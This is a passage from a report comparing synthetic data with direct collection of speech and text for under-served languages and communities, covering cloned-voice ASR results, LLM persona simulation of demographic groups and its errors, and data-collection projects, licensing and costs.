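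The cloned voices of people with dysarthria read sentences from audiobooks, which gave the recogniser a wider range of words. When Singh and colleagues tested on a different collection of impaired speech, from 58 new speakers, fine-tuning on real speech lowered the error rate only from 14.5 to 14.4 per cent, while fine-tuning on cloned speech lowered it to 12.8. This is the clearest case in this section of synthetic speech outperforming real speech.

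The averages also obscure large differences among the eight people. For the three with moderately severe dysarthria, the error rate was 42.2 per cent with real speech, 40.0 with cloned speech and 37.5 with both. For the one with moderate dysarthria, cloned speech raised the error rate from 23.8 to 33.3 per cent. For the person with the most severe dysarthria, 60 per cent of the words were wrong even with real speech.

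Goodarzi and colleagues also tested their recognisers on synthetic children's speech. The recogniser trained only on cloned voices got 2.1 per cent of words wrong on new cloned voices and 16.4 per cent wrong on real children. A developer with only synthetic recordings to test on would have thought the recogniser worked well for children.

### How much to mix in

The best amount of synthetic speech varies a good deal. Singh and colleagues tested eight amounts of cloned speech and got the best result with 15 hours, but errors had risen again by 50 hours. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) found that adding synthetic speech equal to 20 per cent of the real speech helped every speaker it evaluated, so a small amount may work where a large one doesn't.

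The number of voices also matters, but the evidence conflicts on how many work best. More voices generally helped in Bhojpuri, up to the 100 available. In Hindi, Pulikodan and colleagues found that ten cloned voices worked better than one, but 100 or more worked worse than one.

Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, added 500 synthetic utterances to small but increasing numbers of real ones from English speakers with Indian and Korean accents. With three real Indian English utterances, adding the synthetic speech cut the error rate from 19.5 to 16.8 per cent. Above about eight, real speech alone did better than the mix. For Korean accents, this happened at about 25 utterances, or roughly a minute and a half of speech. The number of synthetic utterances stayed at 500 throughout, and a smaller number might have remained useful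 with more real speech.

A further experiment tested why the synthetic speech helped. In one set, a language model altered the pronunciations to fit the accent. In another, the same number of sounds were swapped at random. The random version worked nearly as well, so most of the benefit came from making the recogniser tolerant of odd pronunciation, and little from teaching it how Indian or Korean speakers talk.

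Dialects differ in vocabulary as well as pronunciation. In *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation*, Mitsumori, Mizumoto and Fujita (2026) had a language model write dialect sentences and a standard-language voice read them. Compared with training on synthetic standard speech, training on this speech raised scores for translating dialect speech into English only slightly, from 25.4 to 26.2 for Japanese and from 31.6 to 32.5 for German. Training the speech model to write out the standard-language version before translating raised the Japanese score further, to 28.3.

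Researchers can also pair real speech with machine-made transcripts, instead of pairing text with synthetic voices. Mansour used a recogniser trained on about four hours of Sudanese speech to transcribe some 18,000 clips from television broadcasts, then trained a new one on both sets of speech. The medium model's error rate fell from 62.5 to 57.1 per cent, a better result than any from synthetic voices on that test. The test clips came from the same broadcast collection, which favours the method. On a separate set of recordings, the error rate fell only when Mansour kept just the transcripts with the first recogniser's highest confidence scores.

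## Comparisons of simulated people with real members of under-served groups

Besides cloning the voices of a group's members, researchers use language models to imitate what those people would say. For example, they tell a model to respond as a Black woman in her thirties and have it answer an opinion poll, judge whether a message is offensive, try out a product or write in the group's dialect.

In surveys, this practice is known as silicon sampling. A researcher gives the model a set of attributes such as sex, age and income, has it fill in a whole questionnaire as that person, and repeats this with many sets of attributes to build an artificial population (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*). Researchers use such populations to estimate public opinion, try out a questionnaire before paying to run it, and gauge the reactions of groups that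 are hard to recruit.

The last use is the most tempting for anyone working with an under-served community, because a poll of 1,500 Americans that mirrors the population will include only a handful of Pacific Islanders, while a model can simulate a thousand in an afternoon. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, describe the promise as "cheap access" to rare combinations of identities.

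### Sixteen American identities

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, give two reasons to doubt that promise. First, people seldom state their race, gender or disability when they write online, and the writer of a text that mentions "a blind person" may well be sighted. A model told to speak as a blind person may therefore repeat what sighted people write about blind people. Second, training rewards a model for the most likely continuation, which favours typical answers over the full range. This reason is weaker in theory, because a model that had learned every frequency exactly would reproduce the full range, but later training as an assistant may also narrow the answers.

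The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models. It asked each model to take on 16 American identities covering race, gender, age, disability, and combinations of race and gender. It also recruited 3,200 people online, with 100 responses per group. Some answered as themselves, and others answered as if they belonged to a group other than their own. The researchers could then check whether a model's answers were closer to those of real members or to outsiders' imitations.

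The study applied six measures of similarity to answers from four models, which gave 24 comparisons per question. When the models were asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society, their answers in the role of a person with impaired vision were clearly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons. For a non-binary person, the count was 16. Across two political questions combined, the counts were 27 of 48 for a person with impaired vision and 32 of 48 for a non-binary person. When asked about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border.

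The highest count, 23 out of 24, was for a White person describing life in America. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so the text that does mention it often comes from others. If so, this kind of error depends on who writes the text about a group, and more text will not necessarily fix it. The effect disappeared when the task was to label messages as toxic or not, a task on which people's answers also differed little between groups.

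The models also gave less varied answers than real group members for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. In 100 responses to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. The models' answers as a non-binary person often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant described using both "he" and "they".

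Two remedies helped a little. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought its answers closer to those of real Black men and women, but a gap remained. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its answers as varied as people's on only one of four measures, and at that temperature its output was nonsense.

These models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to last as long as developers keep training models in the same way, but only tests on newer models can show whether this is true.

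### Errors in simulated polls

Morris (2025), in *Synthetic Sampling Report*, compared simulated and real answers for the survey company Verasight. According to Futurism, the test used 1,500 people, 1,500 simulated respondents and six OpenAI models. The average error for the whole population ranged from 4 percentage points for the best model to 23 for the worst, and the average error for demographic subgroups was 8 points. FlowingData (2025) cites errors of up to 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Donald Trump, and 30 points for Pacific Islanders.

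Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports average errors of roughly 15 points for both Hispanic and Black respondents. Chance alone is unlikely to explain an error that large for Black respondents, because a representative sample of 1,500 would include about 180 of them, for a margin of error of about seven points. The figure for Pacific Islanders is weak evidence, because the real sample probably had too few of them to give a reliable answer. On a less familiar question, about local zoning rules, the model predicted the wrong side would lead.

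Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in these results, but academic work has found similar ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a test in Singapore by Tan and colleagues, in which simulation was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese.

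Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested how eight models simulate people with several identities, using 15 rounds of a Pew Research Center survey panel and every combination of identities shared by at least 20 real respondents. Among real people, each identity added its own influence, and opinions became 2.5 times more distinctive as identities combined. But in 75 to 82 per cent of the simulated subgroups with two identities, a single identity explained the answers better than the two added together, and adding a third identity changed almost nothing.

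The models also tended to ignore race and religion, which are the strongest influences on real people's opinions. A persona described as a young Muslim woman might therefore answer much like any other young person. None of the prompting methods tested fixed this.

A simulated poll can miss these differences and still look accurate. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models with a baseline that predicts the survey's average answer for every group. This baseline matched or beat the models in 157 of 164 tests. Most of the models' accuracy therefore came from being close to the overall average, which is weak evidence that they can predict any minority's answers.

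Simulation can exaggerate differences between groups as well as erase them. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another support a policy. If every simulated person gives the more common answer in their group, support becomes 100 per cent and zero. This removes the variety within each group and widens the gap between them from 20 points to 100. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark based on two large surveys, identity predicted attitudes more strongly in models' answers than in those of real respondents. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a study in which samples from GPT-3.5 overstated partisan and racial hostility about sevenfold.

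On other questions, models get the direction of group differences wrong. *Necessary for What?* (2026) compared 11 models' answers on national identity with those of real respondents. Real respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to say that American ancestry is important for being truly American, but six models reversed this difference. A reference model trained on respondents' answers reversed none of the national-identity differences, so the correct pattern could be learned from real data. The language models probably reproduced an assumption about Mexican Americans from their training text.

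### Piloting and calibration

The evidence for simulation is stronger when the aim is to predict how a whole population will respond. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* led by Ashwini Ashokkumar that found models such as GPT-4 could predict the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. But such experiments usually measure the average effect of a message, which a model can predict without knowing how a small group differs from everyone else.

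Simulated respondents are safer to use for piloting a questionnaire, because real people still provide the final answers. A presentation from the National Academies on dietary surveys proposes using them to improve questions, for instance by replacing "How often do you eat fruit?" with a question about the average number of servings. It also warns that people with identical demographic profiles eat very differently and that models can't tell them apart. Wang and colleagues also accept simulation for pilot studies, and where involving people would cost too much or expose them to distressing material. A simulated pilot could still miss wording that members of the group would find puzzling or insulting, so a few of them should read the questions too.

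Another option is calibration, which adjusts simulated answers to match real ones. Kumagae and Kaneko tested it on two large surveys of Americans, using 100 questions from each. They treated a person's full set of answers as a point, rather than checking each question separately, and measured how far each real person was from the nearest simulated one. Their score compares this distance, for the people who were hardest to match, with the equivalent distance among real people. A score of 1 means the simulated group covers the real group as well as another real sample would, and a higher score means it leaves out more kinds of people.

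| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models, before calibration | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six language models, after calibration | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn separately from real frequencies | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Answers drawn using real frequencies and links between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

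Calibration closed about 30 to 50 per cent of the gap, depending on the model and survey, but it required real answers to every question from at least 100 people in each demographic group. With 100 people, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is still about ten points. A study of ten groups would need at least 1,000 real respondents, as many as an ordinary national poll. Simulation was supposed to avoid the work of finding people in hard-to-reach communities, but calibration still requires finding at least 100 in each one.

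The statistical model in the table's last row, which uses no language model, did better than every language model the pair tested, including larger ones such as GPT-5.4. It had an advantage because they fitted it to the same people they used to score it. Still, a researcher who already has 100 real answers per group may gain little by adding simulated respondents. However, *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* cites work in which a combination of language models and statistical methods reconstructed survey results better than either alone.

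Researchers can also collect more data from each person. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) describes a project that built each simulated person from a two-hour interview with a real one. The simulated people matched the real people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the real people repeated their own earlier answers. At two hours each, simulating 100 members of a community would take 200 hours of interviews. This could save effort if researchers planned to ask the same community many further questions, but they would still need to collect the interviews first.

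### Simulated African American English

A simulated person also has to sound like a member of the group. African American English has its own grammar, including the "habitual be", which marks something that happens regularly, as in "he be doing too much". In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models to narrate the life stories of African American speakers and compared the results with transcripts of 272 real interviews. The table shows how many sentences per 10,000 contained each feature.

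| Feature | Real speakers | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Multiple negation ("I don't never have no problems") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |

Gemma and Llama used the dialect form "ain't" far too often, while GPT-4o mini almost never used it. All three used multiple negation much less often than real speakers do. The figures for habitual "be" are less reliable. The software that counted it was 99 per cent accurate on a small test, but the feature appears in only 0.3 per cent of sentences, so false positives can easily outnumber real cases.

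The pair also read ten life stories from each model and found recurring stereotypes, such as absent fathers, violent neighbourhoods, and escape through basketball or the army. GPT-4o mini's stories were also more cheerful than the real interviews. A product team that used these stories instead of talking to Black customers would read about hardship and uplift but learn little about ordinary life.

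Dunlap and McCoy asked for dialect explicitly, but De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave models five turns of a real conversation and asked for the next one without mentioning dialect. At least one of five grammatical features appeared in 5.0 to 7.5 per cent of the generated turns, compared with 14 per cent of the real ones. The real figure comes from only 100 turns, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Fifty generated versions of the same turn shared most of their wording. The version of Gemini that reasons before answering was the best at recognising the dialect and used it least.

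The most favourable evidence comes from *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), in which 228 Black Americans rated continuations of real interviews and tweets without being told which were machine-written. The models had first been given a few authentic examples. On a scale from −2 to 2, raters gave the real interview text 0.39 for sounding like something a Black American would say, and the models' text between 0.85 and 1.01. They didn't generally find the machine text mocking or offensive, although they judged Llama's tweets slightly mocking.

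*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that native speakers rated sentences that a model had converted into the dialect 7.97 out of 10 for realism. The test compared two conversion methods and included no human-written sentences as a benchmark.

These results are compatible with the counts, because a passage may sound more typical than real speech when it packs in the features that readers associate with the dialect. The models also had the benefit of authentic examples. Exaggerating these features may be acceptable in a chatbot, but it is a bigger problem in training data, where a later model would learn the wrong frequencies and contexts. De Timmerman and colleagues had no speakers of the dialect among their raters, so they couldn't tell whether speakers would have noticed the difference.

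### Training on machine-written biographies

A model trained on simulated people can also learn exaggerated associations between groups of people and jobs. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 27,752 English biographies of people in 28 professions. They first trained the model on the human-written biographies, then had it write new ones and trained it on those, for five rounds. In the main version of the experiment, they continued training the previous round's model each time and discarded the earlier synthetic text.

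The researchers produced the biographies in two ways. In the "seeded" runs, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In the "few-shot" runs, it read three real biographies and wrote a new one. After each round, the model had to choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician, for real people it had not seen. The gender gap is the difference in its accuracy between men and women in the same profession, averaged with extra weight on large differences. The researchers also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

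| Rounds after the first training | Gap, human text | Gap, seeded | Gap, few-shot | Knowledge, human text | Knowledge, seeded | Knowledge, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 38.2 | 39.5 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 33.8 | 26.9 |
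| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | – | 32.1 | 24.6 |

In the seeded run, the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 points after one round, while perplexity improved from 16.1 to 13.6. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before the usual warning signs of model collapse appear. However, they measured perplexity on each round's own training text. Generated biographies are more predictable than real ones, so perplexity would improve even if the model were getting no better at predicting human writing.

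In the few-shot run, the gap peaked at 18.8 and ended at 13.5, almost where it started. By then the model was no better than guessing on general knowledge, and its accuracy at recognising professions had fallen from 80 to 72 per cent. The gap may have narrowed only because the model had become worse for everyone.

General knowledge also fell in the seeded run, but the human-text run suggests that the synthetic text wasn't the main cause. After four more rounds of training on the same human biographies, the model scored 34.6, close to the seeded run's 33.8. Repeated training on a narrow set of biographies seems to make a small model forget other things, whether the text is human or synthetic. The gender gap stayed between 11 and 13 points with human text but reached 20 with seeded text, which supports the paper's claim about bias.

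The clearest support comes from a second version, in which each round of training restarted from the same model. The seeded gap was 17.5 after one round and 17.9 after five, while the knowledge score fell only to 39.1. A single round of synthetic text was enough to widen the gap, and a single round is closer to what developers do than five rounds of self-training.

The change was uneven across professions. In the main seeded run, the model at first recognised female nurses 9 points more often than male nurses, and by the end the difference was 43 points. For surgeons, the difference almost disappeared. The experiment covers one small model, one language and only two genders, both of which appear often in English text. It doesn't show what would happen to a group that appears rarely, whose members the starting model may describe mostly through stereotypes.

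## Projects that collect data directly: methods, costs and control

Even a simulated poll needs real people's answers for calibration. Several large projects now collect language data directly, and their own reports are the main evidence of what collection can achieve. Most of these reports give page counts and hours of audio, so they are better evidence of how much a project gathered than of whether language tools improved.

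### Finding text that people have already published

Data Science for Social Impact measured how little of Common Crawl is in African languages, then recruited 85 contributors in 19 countries for its AfirkaLLM project. The contributors chose 700 web addresses with text in 34 languages. A web crawler starts from a list of addresses and follows the links it finds, so one address can lead it to hundreds of pages it would otherwise miss.

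Common Crawl's late-2025 crawl then gathered 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains. The laboratory reports that the number of African domains grew 38-fold and that the archive gained 343,000 pages in African languages, or 490 for each address supplied. Compared with the previous crawl, pages in Setswana rose by 279 per cent, in Sango by 259 per cent and in Luganda by 160 per cent. Common Crawl's coverage also changes for other reasons, but increases this large are unlikely to be a coincidence.

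The gain in usable text is smaller, since only 109,062 pages passed the laboratory's language check, though that is still a lot for 85 people to have gathered. The new African-language pages make up only about 1 in 84 of the pages gathered, which suggests that even African websites are mostly in languages such as English and French. A campaign like this can't find text that nobody has published, so projects have to record speech for languages that are mainly spoken.

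### One voice project, step by step

CLEAR Global, the non-profit involved in the Hausa and Chichewa speech experiments, set up a recording platform in 2025, which it describes in *TWB Voice*. It has also published a playbook for other teams. According to the playbook's *Introduction*, around four billion people speak languages that lack the data for voice technology.

A project first needs prompts to give people something to say. In CLEAR Global's *Guidelines for sentence and prompt collection*, these are either sentences to read aloud or open questions and pictures. Reading aloud produces predictable speech that already has a transcript, while questions and pictures produce more natural speech that someone has to transcribe. Software can extract sentences from existing documents, but people still have to read them. CLEAR Global's *Reviewing the sentences* warns that a grammatical sentence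 may be culturally sensitive or, like the generated Javanese sentences, use words from another variety of the language.

To recruit contributors, CLEAR Global used WhatsApp groups, recording marathons and leaderboards, according to *Approaches to community engagement*. Experienced speakers called Language Leads adapted its messages to each community and answered questions. Contributors earned points they could exchange for money, and the organisation found that helping with the cost of mobile data also raised participation. *Strategies to keep people involved* explains that people readily help for a short time but are harder to keep, so active contributors could be promoted to "trusted linguist" and check other people's recordings. Recruiting this way probably favours younger people with smartphones, so a project that wants elders' speech may need to visit them.

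CLEAR Global asks for consent in two stages, described in *Informed consent*. Contributors accept general terms when they register, then a separate form for voice recordings. The form explains how CLEAR Global will use and check the recordings, and that contributors can withdraw consent and have their data deleted.

*Guidelines for recording* recommends speaking at a moderate speed in a quiet place, with the microphone at the right distance, and rerecording any sentence in which the speaker hesitates or trails off. This gives clean audio, but patients in a clinic often hesitate, so a project meant to transcribe conversations should record some conversations.

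A second contributor then listens to each clip. Under CLEAR Global's *Guidelines for validation*, this person approves a clip if the voice is clear, with no slurring, mumbling or rushing, and rejects it if words are missing or several people are talking. Language Leads also check a random selection of recordings and approvals, according to *Language Leads and spot checking*. The rule against slurring would exclude many people with dysarthria, though it makes sense for most purposes.

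According to *Downloading data for publishing*, CLEAR Global releases every recording with valid consent, sorted into approved, rejected and pending. Each clip comes with the speaker's language variety, year of birth, country, gender and education, but not their name. Developers can therefore check whether a recogniser works as well for women as for men, which was impossible with the Chichewa tests. Users must accept access terms and may not use the recordings commercially. If a contributor asks for deletion, CLEAR Global tells people who have downloaded the data, but it can't remove the recording from models already trained on it.

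### Project Vaani in India

The Indian Institute of Science and its partner ARTPARK launched Project Vaani with Google in 2022. According to *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026), local coordinators in each district sign up at least 800 speakers, aged 20 to 70 and balanced by gender. Each speaker looks at pictures on a phone and says whatever comes to mind, in the language they use at home, for no more than 15 minutes in total. Because speakers don't have to read, the method also works for people who can't and for languages with no settled writing system.

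Each district has its own set of 1,700 to 2,000 newly taken pictures, some showing local subjects. The project requires consent forms and checks identity documents to confirm that speakers live where they say they do. Transcribers must come from the same district as the speakers. To save money, the team transcribes only 5 to 10 per cent of the audio.

The table compares the targets in Hugging Face's *HuggingFace, IISc partner to supercharge model building on India's diverse languages* with the totals in Project Vaani's *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India*.

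| | Target | Delivered | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of speech | 150,000 | 31,278 | 21% |
| Hours transcribed | 15,000 | 2,122 | 14% |
| Speakers | 1 million | 156,208 | 16% |
| Districts | 773 | 165 | 21% |

At the average pace so far, covering the remaining 608 districts would take more than a decade. Pulikodan and colleagues call the process operationally challenging, resource-intensive and time-consuming. Yet the fifth of the target collected so far is already larger than any earlier open collection of Indian speech. The largest of those had about 23,700 hours in 22 languages, whereas Vaani has 105.

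That number of languages overstates the project's coverage. Adding up its state-by-state figures shows that Hindi accounts for nearly half of the hours, while 57 languages have less than ten hours each, and 25 of those have less than one. Santali, which has millions of speakers, has about six hours, and Paniya has four minutes. But the project also recorded 480 hours of Chakma, 468 of Garo and 120 of Wancho, which few developers would have collected otherwise.

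The imbalance arises because Vaani samples districts and records whatever language people there choose to speak. In the north-eastern state where it recorded Wancho, about three quarters of the speech is in Hindi. This gives a realistic picture of how people in a district talk, but collecting enough speech in a small language requires a separate project.

Researchers are already using the recordings. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) describes a speech recogniser pretrained on 29,912 hours of Vaani audio without transcripts. This kind of pretraining teaches a model the patterns of speech from sound alone, so the untranscribed nine tenths of the collection are useful too. The project has also announced a collection of atypical speech, including speech affected by neurological conditions.

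### LINGUA Africa's 26 projects

Vaani is one large project with a single method, while LINGUA Africa gives grants to many smaller ones. Its backers are the Masakhane African Languages Hub, the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm. According to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026), the programme received more than 800 applications from 64 countries and announced 26 winners in August 2026, about 3 per cent of applicants. In Africa at least, then, money is scarcer than people willing to do the work.

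Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the winners, which together cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. Some fill gaps that no amount of web crawling could:

- Arusha Technical College is building an open, community-led resource for Tanzanian Sign Language.
- HausaNLP, a Nigerian group, is adapting speech models to four regional varieties of Hausa.
- Makerere University in Uganda is recording speech about maternal and child health in Luganda, Acholi, Dholuo, Dinka and Juba Arabic.

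Four of the projects include Chichewa, and one of these is a voice platform for health and farming in rural Malawi. Speech recorded for such a platform might well include the phrase for a woman's waters breaking.

There is little evidence yet of what the programme has delivered. The awards are less than four months old, and Microsoft has described aims rather than results. According to Vota (2026) in *Apply Now*, data-creation projects can receive up to $50,000 in cash and $50,000 in computing credits, and projects that put tools into use can receive up to $250,000 in cash. At the lowest hourly costs that DeRenzi and colleagues estimate for real speech, $50,000 would pay for 330 to 500 hours. That amount may still be useful, because in their Hausa experiment the recogniser gained nearly all of its accuracy from the first 250 hours.

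### The coalition of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, 60 partners announced a five-year goal to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). AI models serve these people's languages badly. The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane and the Indian Institute of Science, but not CLEAR Global or Meta, whose speech recogniser covers 1,600 languages.

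The partners plan to build openly licensed data, create tests to track progress, turn the data into tools, and protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty (a community's authority over how others collect, store and use its data). The full text, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, does not include a budget, a list of languages or a minimum quality standard, so "able to use" could be interpreted very loosely. Meta, for example, counts a language as supported even when its recogniser gets nearly a fifth of the letters wrong.

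The partners also haven't settled who will decide these matters, and they expect to work out the coalition's structure and governance over the coming year. ABC News reports that a secretariat will track each signatory's promises and that the Gates Foundation may nudge partners to fill larger gaps. No arrangement so far lets anyone enforce these promises.

Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on deploying AI for social benefit, admitted at the launch that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". Her statement carries some weight because it goes against the company's interest. It is consistent with the latest Claude model scoring nearly as well in Yoruba as in English, because that score comes from a translated exam in one of Africa's more widely spoken languages.

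### Who controls the recordings

Even when people consent to data collection, someone still has to decide how the data is used afterwards. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, kept that decision for itself. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read Māori phrases aloud, producing some 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build a Māori speech recogniser, and refused to sell them to outside companies or release them publicly. Instead it wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, that requires users to ask permission and to use the data in ways that benefit Māori. Te Hiku started with advantages that few communities have, including a trusted radio station, its own engineers and a language with official status.

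The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, set out a similar idea for Indigenous data in general. They differ from ordinary research ethics mainly in emphasizing the community. A consent form like CLEAR Global's lets each speaker decide about their own voice, but a story that one person records may belong, by local custom, to a whole family or clan. The people who worked on Kanien'kéha met a similar problem when the community objected to using the voices of the dead.

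Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform, lets communities upload datasets on their own terms, which offers a middle way between Te Hiku's control and open release. Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told the Associated Press that the "original sin" of many AI tools was training on language data taken from the internet.

The terms of use can be confusing. Common Voice, Mozilla's volunteer speech project, releases its data with no rights reserved, according to its *Community Playbook*. Yet the Mozilla Data Collective listing for Common Voice (2025) recordings in Twi also forbids users to re-share the dataset or try to identify speakers. Someone who has waived all rights can't normally restrict copying, so the ban probably binds only people who accept the platform's terms. Anyone who gets the files elsewhere may be free to use them as they like.

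The projects have made quite different choices:

| Project | Who may use the data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, Twi | Anyone | No identifying speakers, no re-sharing |
| Project Vaani | Anyone, including companies | Credit the source |
| LINGUA Africa | Varies, but projects must release open resources | Depends on each project's licence |
| CLEAR Global's TWB Voice | Non-commercial users who accept the terms | Credit the source |
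| Te Hiku Media | People whom Te Hiku approves | Use must benefit Māori |

An open licence makes it more likely that a popular chatbot will learn the language. It also lets a wealthy company profit from sentences that people recorded for a few dollars or for nothing. A non-commercial licence prevents that, but it also stops a start-up in Kano or Lilongwe from building a paid product without permission. The better choice depends on what the speakers want, so somebody has to ask them. The Gates coalition promises both open licences and data sovereignty, but its governance is unfinished, and its members will have to decide what happens when a community doesn't want its data to be open.

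In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, argues that technologists tend to treat Indigenous languages as raw material and assume that speakers want the same tools as everyone else. In Bird's view, treating local knowledge as a commodity can undermine the people with authority over it, and so repeat what endangered the languages. Bird wants outsiders to begin with what the community is trying to do, which may not involve a speech recogniser.

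### Cost and speed

The most obvious objection to direct collection is its cost. Recording 500 hours in each of the world's 7,000 languages at $100 to $150 an hour would cost between $350 million and $525 million. At the full cost of the Nigerian recordings, the total would be several times higher. Even the low figure is unrealistic, because many languages have too few speakers to record that much. The total is of the same order of magnitude as the $1 billion that the Gates Foundation has committed to AI for health, education and farming. A village or university department could not come close to affording it, but the companies and governments that say they want these languages covered could.

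A project also does not need to collect everything. CLEAR Global's *Language technology for humanitarian action* (2024) argues that filling the data gaps completely would be costly but that filling them partly would still do a lot of good. The Hausa results support this.

Collection is also slow, but recordings remain useful even though models improve quickly during a five-year project. SraVaani's developers used speech that Vaani had been gathering for years, and developers can train and test next year's models on the same files. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the language datasets would be worth building even if AI stopped improving now.

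Synthetic data has the advantage of speed in an emergency. If an epidemic reaches a region whose language has no speech tools, a team could generate thousands of sentences about symptoms in a day, while recruiting speakers, recording them and checking the recordings would take weeks. The team would still need a few speakers to check the sentences before anyone relied on them.

### The burden on small communities

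Money can't make up for a shortage of speakers. If all 300 speakers of Skolt Sami in Finland, including children, each recorded 15 minutes, the maximum in Vaani, they would produce 75 hours of speech. An hour of speech usually takes several hours to transcribe, so the few people who write the language well would face hundreds of hours of work. The same people probably also teach the language, translate official documents and respond to researchers.

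This is a good argument for using synthetic data in such languages, although the same overworked people would have to check it. A practical compromise is to get more out of each hour they work. Archives may already hold recordings that need only transcripts and permission. Projects could also record activities that would happen anyway, such as lessons or storytelling, so that the community benefits even if no model is ever trained on the audio.

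### Extraction

Bird's criticism applies to many of the projects above, which get their money mostly from American companies and foundations. According to Vota, LINGUA Africa's priority sectors include farming, health, education and finance. These are sensible choices, but the funders made them, and a community might have preferred to record songs, land disputes or jokes.

The programme addresses part of the criticism. Of the 26 winners, 21 are based in Africa, and foreign applicants had to show a meaningful partnership with people there. One winner, based in France, will collect speech rich in local culture in three languages of western Cameroon. The Gates coalition likewise promises to return value to communities through local ownership and support for local research, though it hasn't said how much or who will check.

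Using synthetic data instead of collecting it directly still involves taking data from people. A model that writes Chichewa learned it from Chichewa text, which developers mostly took from the web without asking. The people who wrote that text had no chance to refuse, and they have no consent form to withdraw. Voice cloning adds another problem, because a person who agreed to record ten sentences may not have agreed to a machine reading thousands more in their voice. A project that intends to synthesise speech should say so on its consent form.

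### Money for other needs

Donors might do more good by spending the money on clinics or teachers. This concern is more pressing now because 26 of the 34 wealthiest countries cut their development aid last year (Pollard, 2026, *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI*). The coalition's supporters respond that language data improves other services, since a health service can't use software that doesn't recognise its patients' speech.

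That reply depends on how good the services are. The coalition itself acknowledges that people also need electricity, internet connections and cheap devices. Early figures for Adi Vaani, an Indian government platform unrelated to Project Vaani, suggest that data and software alone don't attract users. Native speakers contribute text and recordings, which experts check. IANS's *AI-powered 'Adi Vaani' bridging digital divide for tribal communities* (2026) reports that government institutes had contributed about 1.39 million sentences by mid-October 2026. The platform translates text in nine tribal languages, some with millions of speakers, but has around 6,500 monthly users. That number may grow, since the platform is only a year old.

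The sums are fairly small by the standards of aid. *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (Cheney, 2025) describes a joint effort by the Gates Foundation and donors from Germany, Britain and Canada. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of just under $5 million over 40 months to build models and tools for a billion people, or half a cent per person. Stopping such grants would free up little money for clinics. The objection that the money would be better spent elsewhere is stronger when a government pays for a national corpus but has no plan to use it.

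### When there is no money to collect

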